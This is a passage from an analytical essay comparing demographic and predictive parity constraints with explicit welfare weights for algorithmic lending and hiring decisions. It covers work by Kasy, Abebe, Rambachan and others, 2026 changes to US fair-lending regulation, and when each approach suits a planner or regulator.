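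Kasy places demographic parity between the two paradigms because it doesn't allow gaps justified by merit, but still equalises decisions rather than welfare. Suppose members of B start half a unit of welfare worse off than members of A, and a loan adds one unit. Equal approval rates would leave B half a unit behind on average, and closing that gap would require an approval rate for B 50 percentage points higher than A's.

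As a compromise, Kasy also allows the planner to count both profits and applicants' welfare. If the planner in the original lending example adds 0.25 to the lender's profit for every loan that a member of B repays, B's cut-off falls to 0.4 and A's stays at 0.5. The lender then makes 625 loans in A and 500 in B. This policy's value is 206.3, compared with 200 under demographic parity. If loans never harm borrowers, adding non-negative weights to profit can't deny a loan to anyone the lender would otherwise have approved.

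### Kasy and Abebe's three limits

Kasy and Abebe earlier identified three limits of fairness definitions. They illustrated each with a change that achieves predictive parity but makes outcomes more unequal.

One limit of these definitions is that they legitimise inequality based on merit. Suppose an employer knows only which of two equally large groups each applicant belongs to. In group A, 60% of applicants would be productive, compared with 40% in group B. Wages are low enough that hiring everybody is profitable, so the employer does. Predictive parity fails because the hires from group A are more productive on average than those from group B. The employer then learns to identify productive applicants perfectly and hires only them. Predictive parity now holds because every hire is productive, but half the applicants have no job.

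Another limit is narrow bracketing, which means considering only how the algorithm treats people and ignoring inequality elsewhere. Suppose half of each group is productive, members of A start with one unit of welfare and members of B with none, and a job adds one unit. A subsidy leads the employer to hire everyone in B and the productive half of A, so everybody has at least one unit. Without the subsidy, the employer hires the productive half of each group, which satisfies predictive parity but leaves a quarter of the population with nothing and raises the variance of welfare from 0.19 to 0.5.

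The remaining limit is that comparing groups ignores inequality within them. In the example, the first group has equal numbers of people with productivity 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second has equal numbers with productivity 1 and 2. The employer hires everyone with a productivity of at least 1, so average productivity among those hired is 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. To equalise the averages, the employer stops hiring people in the second group with productivity 1. Each person's welfare is their productivity, plus 1 if they have a job, so the people who lose their jobs were already worse off than the rest of their group. Nobody gains, so this is also a case of levelling down.

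These examples are a stronger objection to predictive parity than to demographic parity. Hiring everybody in the first example satisfies demographic parity, and switching to perfect prediction violates it. But removing the subsidy in the second example also achieves demographic parity, even though the subsidy helped the poorer group. Demographic parity also ignores how the employer chooses people within each group.

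Kasy and Abebe also object that fairness definitions don't address who chooses the algorithm's objective. They link that choice to ownership and control of data and algorithms, and propose implied welfare weights as one measure of people's social power. If a lender's decisions make sense only for a planner who counts some applicants four times as much as others, the system serves the favored applicants' interests as if they had more influence over it.

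Implied welfare weights reflect power only in a limited sense. A borrower may have a high weight only because lending to them is profitable, and may have no say in how the lender operates. The weights measure how the lender's decisions favour different people, and an error in the estimated benefits would change the measured weights even if no one's power changed. To find out who can change the lender's objective, an investigator has to look at ownership, contracts and regulation.

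### Putting equity in the objective

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, by Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), works out what a planner with explicit group weights should do. The planner has a limited number of places and maximises

Σ ψ_g θ(x, g) t(x, g) P(x, g)

Here ψ_g is group g's weight and x is a set of characteristics. For people with those characteristics, θ is the average outcome of interest (such as repayment), P is their share of the population, and t is their chance of being selected, which the planner chooses.

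As in the lending example, the best rule gives each group a cut-off that is inversely proportional to its weight.

The welfare weights don't affect how the planner trains the prediction model. The planner makes the predictions as accurate as possible, using every informative characteristic, including group membership, and accounts for equity only when setting the cut-offs. Building a parity constraint into training, by contrast, may reduce accuracy and change the ranking of people within a group.

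Rambachan and colleagues find that biased data don't change this conclusion. Suppose a lender's records understate the repayment probability of B's members by 0.1. A planner who knows this can train on the records, add 0.1 to the predictions for B, and then apply the cut-offs. The planner would ignore the data only if they contained no information about the outcome of interest. In practice, it is hard to know how large the correction should be.

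The policy implications depend on two assumptions. The first is that the planner can use group membership when making decisions, since it could not apply the weights if separate cut-offs were banned. The second is that the function values a person's selection according to θ. If θ is repayment, the planner is adding up what Kasy calls merit, which matches applicants' welfare only if their benefit from a loan is proportional to their chance of repaying it. Otherwise, the planner needs a separate estimate of the benefits.

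Rambachan and colleagues also consider a regulator who oversees private firms, some of them prejudiced. Firms can predict better when they can use more characteristics, but prejudiced firms can also choose characteristics that screen out the disadvantaged group. If the regulator can't see how firms decide, it may be worth restricting which characteristics they use. If firms fully disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can instead let them use anything predictive and require prejudiced firms to decide as unprejudiced ones would. The model assumes that people with the same characteristics have the same average outcomes in each group, and that the regulator wants only to limit discrimination. It therefore doesn't show how to make a private lender adopt a weight of 1.5.

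### Recent methods that optimise welfare directly

Newer methods let a planner pursue a distributional aim without naming any groups. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) maximises the average outcome of the worst-off fraction α of the population. This α is different from the one in alpha fairness. Suppose one policy gives four people outcomes of 2, 6, 8 and 12, and another gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7. The first has the higher overall average, but the second is better for the worst-off quarter, whose outcome is 4 instead of 2, and for the worst-off half, whose average is 4.5 instead of 4.

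The people in the worst-off fraction can change with the policy, so the planner can't list them in advance. Fan and colleagues therefore estimate the outcome level that marks the top of this fraction for each policy, and average the outcomes up to that level. In data from an American job-training experiment, policies designed for the bottom 25% or 30% performed well on a range of welfare measures. Policies designed for the bottom 80% or for everybody could cause large losses for the bottom 25%.

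Their objective also offers some protection when the population changes. The average of the worst-off quarter equals the lowest average the policy could produce in any new population where no type of person is more than four times as common as before. A planner who worries about such changes can therefore account for them in the objective, whereas a policy that achieves parity in one population may not achieve it in another.

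In *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026) study a planner who must learn how much people benefit from a good while distributing it. In each round, the planner assigns each person a probability of receiving the good, observes how much the recipients benefit, and updates the estimates. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates for people with little data, so the planner continues to learn about them.

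The method works with several families of welfare functions. Suppose one unit is available per round, worth 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben. A planner who maximises the total always gives it to Ana. One who maximises the lower of their expected benefits gives Ana a one-third chance and Ben a two-thirds chance, so each expects 2/3. One who maximises the product of their expected benefits gives each a half chance. Under all these functions, welfare doesn't fall when everybody's benefit rises, so making everybody worse off to close a gap never increases welfare.

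A planner with an explicit objective can also compare changes outside the selection rule. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) calculate how the best achievable welfare varies with a programme's capacity, data and quality. Their case studies cover employment services in Germany and cash transfers in Ethiopia. If extra places would add more welfare per euro than data, the planner should move money from data to places. A parity constraint can't compare the value of expanding the programme with the value of closing a gap.

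### Equal treatment as a right

Under a weighted sum of welfare, a large enough gain to one person can justify any loss to another. A planner who weights gains to B's members 1.5 times as much as gains to A's will still turn down a member of B if someone in A would gain more than 1.5 times as much. Anyone who regards equal treatment as a right will object that gains to others, however large, shouldn't justify violating it. A constraint fits this view because it rules out decisions that violate the right before the planner compares the rest.

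One can calculate the multiplier on such a constraint without treating the right as tradable. The multiplier measures how much the planner must give up to comply in a particular population, whereas a chosen weight reflects how much the planner is willing to give up. When the recession reduced B's repayment probabilities, the ratio implied by parity rose to 1.92, and the lender still had to comply. A planner with a fixed weight of 1.5 would have let B's approval rate fall.

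The argument supports parity constraints only if the right concerns group rates. A right to have the same standard applied to one's application would rule out a cut-off of 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other, even though these produce equal approval rates. That right fits better with individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly whatever their groups. Someone who defends demographic parity as a right has to explain why a group is entitled to an equal approval rate when a member of the other group loses a loan as a result.

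A practical advantage of constraints is that a regulator can apply them without comparing utilities between people. It can require equal approval rates, for example, without deciding whether a loan does more for a young parent than for a pensioner. But to choose a constraint, the regulator still has to judge which people a refusal harms, even though it does not need a full estimate of everyone's benefits. Ben-Porat and colleagues showed by example that equal opportunity can harm the disadvantaged group when people who default also value their loans.

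### What a regulator can verify

A regulator can check demographic parity without seeing the algorithm, using only a list of decisions and applicants' groups. With 1,000 applicants in each group and approval rates near 50%, the estimated gap has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points.

To check a lender's weights against its decisions, an auditor also needs to know the benefits. If B's average benefit at a given repayment probability could be anywhere between 80% and 125% of A's, decisions that appear to imply a weight ratio of 1.5 are consistent with any ratio from 1.2 to 1.9. Two auditors with the same records could reasonably disagree about whether the lender had used the required weights. The regulator could solve this by specifying how to calculate the benefits and then inspecting the decision rule itself, but this requires the kind of disclosure that Rambachan and colleagues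 recommend.

Some parity constraints are harder to verify than others. A lender can measure predictive parity among its borrowers, but equal opportunity also depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid. Kasy notes that data from past decisions can give misleading estimates for refused applicants if earlier decision-makers used information that is missing from the records. A regulator who can't run an experiment may find equal opportunity almost as hard to check as welfare weights.

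### Anti-discrimination law in late 2026

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision-maker improperly takes group membership into account, from disparate impact, where a policy affects groups differently without a sufficient business reason. A lender that sets separate cut-offs by race is most exposed to a claim of disparate treatment, whether it chose them to apply explicit welfare weights or to achieve parity.

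Credit regulation treated the two approaches differently. Disparate-impact liability gave lenders a reason to measure gaps between groups and to look for neutral rules that would reduce them. The nearest equivalent to an explicit group weight was the special purpose credit programme, which let lenders offer credit to a disadvantaged class of people.

The federal government restricted both in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, amends the regulation that implements the main federal law against discrimination in credit. According to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, the rule effectively ends disparate-impact liability under that law. It also prohibits for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies for a special purpose programme.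 Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives race, sex and religion as examples of these characteristics.

The rule is part of a wider change. In April 2025, a presidential order directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). That month, seven agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose programmes, according to *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026).

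Courts may not accept the new reading of the law. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives July 21, 2026 as the rule's effective date and calls the courts' likely response unclear. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

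While the rule is in force, a for-profit American lender has less legal reason to reduce gaps between groups and less freedom to favour a racial group openly. Welfare weights based on low income or wealth don't name a protected group. They would also direct help to poor applicants in both groups, as a prioritarian would want, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to compensate a particular group for past discrimination.

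### Injustice that neither approach measures

Choosing between parity and welfare weights can distract from the question of whether the system should exist. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) imagines that journalists had found no racial disparity in the Compas risk scores. People could still debate whether a state may jail people for crimes they haven't yet committed. Fairness research mainly compares how a system treats different defendants. Narayanan points out that one can also ask what the state owes any defendant, or how the whole system affects society.

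Vendors of hiring software often advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the video. A tool like this could select equal shares of every group and still score candidates arbitrarily. In other cases, such as false accusations of welfare fraud, people may most need an explanation and a chance to appeal.

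Welfare analysis can cover some of these harms, such as the distress of a false accusation or the time wasted on a meaningless interview, if the analyst includes them in people's utilities. But if a person has a right to a hearing even when it wouldn't make anyone better off, utilities can't represent that right. Hu and Chen give a similar warning about their own approach, calling utility a partial perspective. They don't want welfare economics to be the main academic source of ideas about how a just society distributes goods.

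Narayanan gives one reason to calculate weights even for someone who prefers parity. Somebody has to decide how strong a redistributive correction should be, even if describing it as technical seems to avoid a political argument. The implied ratio of 1.5 makes part of that decision visible. Showing this may also make the policy harder to defend politically. Narayanan cites a 2017 warning by Solon Barocas that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people recognised this.

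Narayanan thinks fairness metrics should be used as diagnostics and never as constraints. Unequal approval rates would then prompt an investigation of the whole process, which might lead to improving the data, adding an appeals procedure or abandoning the system.

### Whether the welfare reading is trivial

If planners can have any weights, the welfare reading seems to explain nothing. Suppose a lender chooses borrowers by drawing names from a hat, and every loan benefits its recipient. A planner who gives a weight of 1 to the people drawn and 0 to everyone else would make the same decisions. Hu and Chen use positive weights that follow a classifier's scores, but a classifier with absurd scores would have such weights too. So the fact that some weights would lead to a lender's decisions isn't evidence that those decisions are fair, sensible or intended to promote anyone's welfare.

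The objection is correct about unrestricted weights, but it is much weaker once the analyst limits what the weights can depend on. Suppose a lender chooses 10 of 20 applicants, with ten in each group, and everyone's benefit is positive and different. There are 184,756 possible selections. If everyone in a group must have the same weight, a planner always picks the members of each group who would benefit most. That leaves only 11 selections, one for each way of dividing the ten loans between the groups. A lottery would almost certainly produce a selection that isn't optimal under any pair of group weights.

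Changes in the weights are informative under the same kind of restriction. When weights are constant within groups and benefits are proportional to repayment, demographic parity multiplies B's relative weight by 1.5 in the original example, while predictive parity multiplies it by 0.67. An analyst can use these numbers to distinguish the two policies, even though both cost the lender the same amount and count as fair by some definition. If the analyst lets each person's weight vary freely, the analyst learns little more from the change than who gained or lost a loan.

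An analyst can learn more by observing decisions in two populations, before and after B's repayment probabilities improve. The implied ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.22 for a lender that maintains parity but stays the same for a planner with constant weights. If benefits still depend on repayment in the same way, the analyst can therefore tell which principle fits the decisions better, even though the two were indistinguishable at first.

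Sometimes no non-negative weights can justify the decisions made under a fairness constraint. Suppose the planner can choose how many loans to make and values the lender's profit plus a weighted benefit for each borrower who repays. Under demographic parity, the lender refuses a member of A whose repayment probability is just below 0.6, although the loan would bring an expected profit of nearly 0.1. To justify that refusal, the planner would need a weight of about −0.17 on A. Although non-negative weights can justify lending more to B, they can't justify refusing profitable loans that would also benefit members of A.

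This conclusion depends on the planner's objective and on the assumption that the loans are beneficial. Given both, the negative weight shows that concern for the borrowers and the lender isn't enough to justify the refusals, so anyone who defends the refusals has to value equal approval rates for their own sake.

The objection still applies to claims about motives. It also applies to forecasts, because weights inferred from one set of decisions can't predict the lender's next decisions without independent evidence that the lender will keep the same weights.

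### When to use each approach

Explicit weights work best when a public agency distributes something scarce, is responsible for the welfare of everyone who might receive it, and has good evidence about the benefits. A cash-transfer programme that began with a randomised trial is a good example. The agency can publish its weights, let people dispute them, and update its decisions as needs change. It should probably base the weights on individual disadvantage where that can be measured, and use group membership only if it adds relevant information or if the group itself has a claim.

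Explicit welfare weights are also preferable when some people benefit so much more than others that equal rates would be harmful. Diabetes screening is an extreme case, in which a common risk threshold was better for both groups than parity.

A constraint is more suitable when a regulator can see private firms' decisions but not their methods, and has no reliable estimates of benefits. It works best if people broadly agree on what the decision is worth to applicants and if the gap between groups probably reflects prejudice or faulty measurement. Demographic parity is the easiest constraint to check. The regulator should still compare each group's outcomes before and after the constraint takes effect, and relax or redesign it if both groups lose.

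A constraint is also the natural choice for a right that the decision-maker must respect regardless of the consequences. The constraint should state the right itself. If everyone is entitled to an appeal or to a decision that ignores their religion, the regulator should require that, since equal approval rates guarantee neither.

If the aim is to prevent a disadvantaged group from falling too far, guaranteeing a minimum level of welfare is often better than parity or fixed weights. The minimum continues to protect the group when its prospects get worse, which fixed weights do not, and unlike parity, it doesn't require taking benefits away from the other group just to close a gap. The planner must make sure the budget can support the minimum and measure welfare well enough to know when someone has fallen below it.
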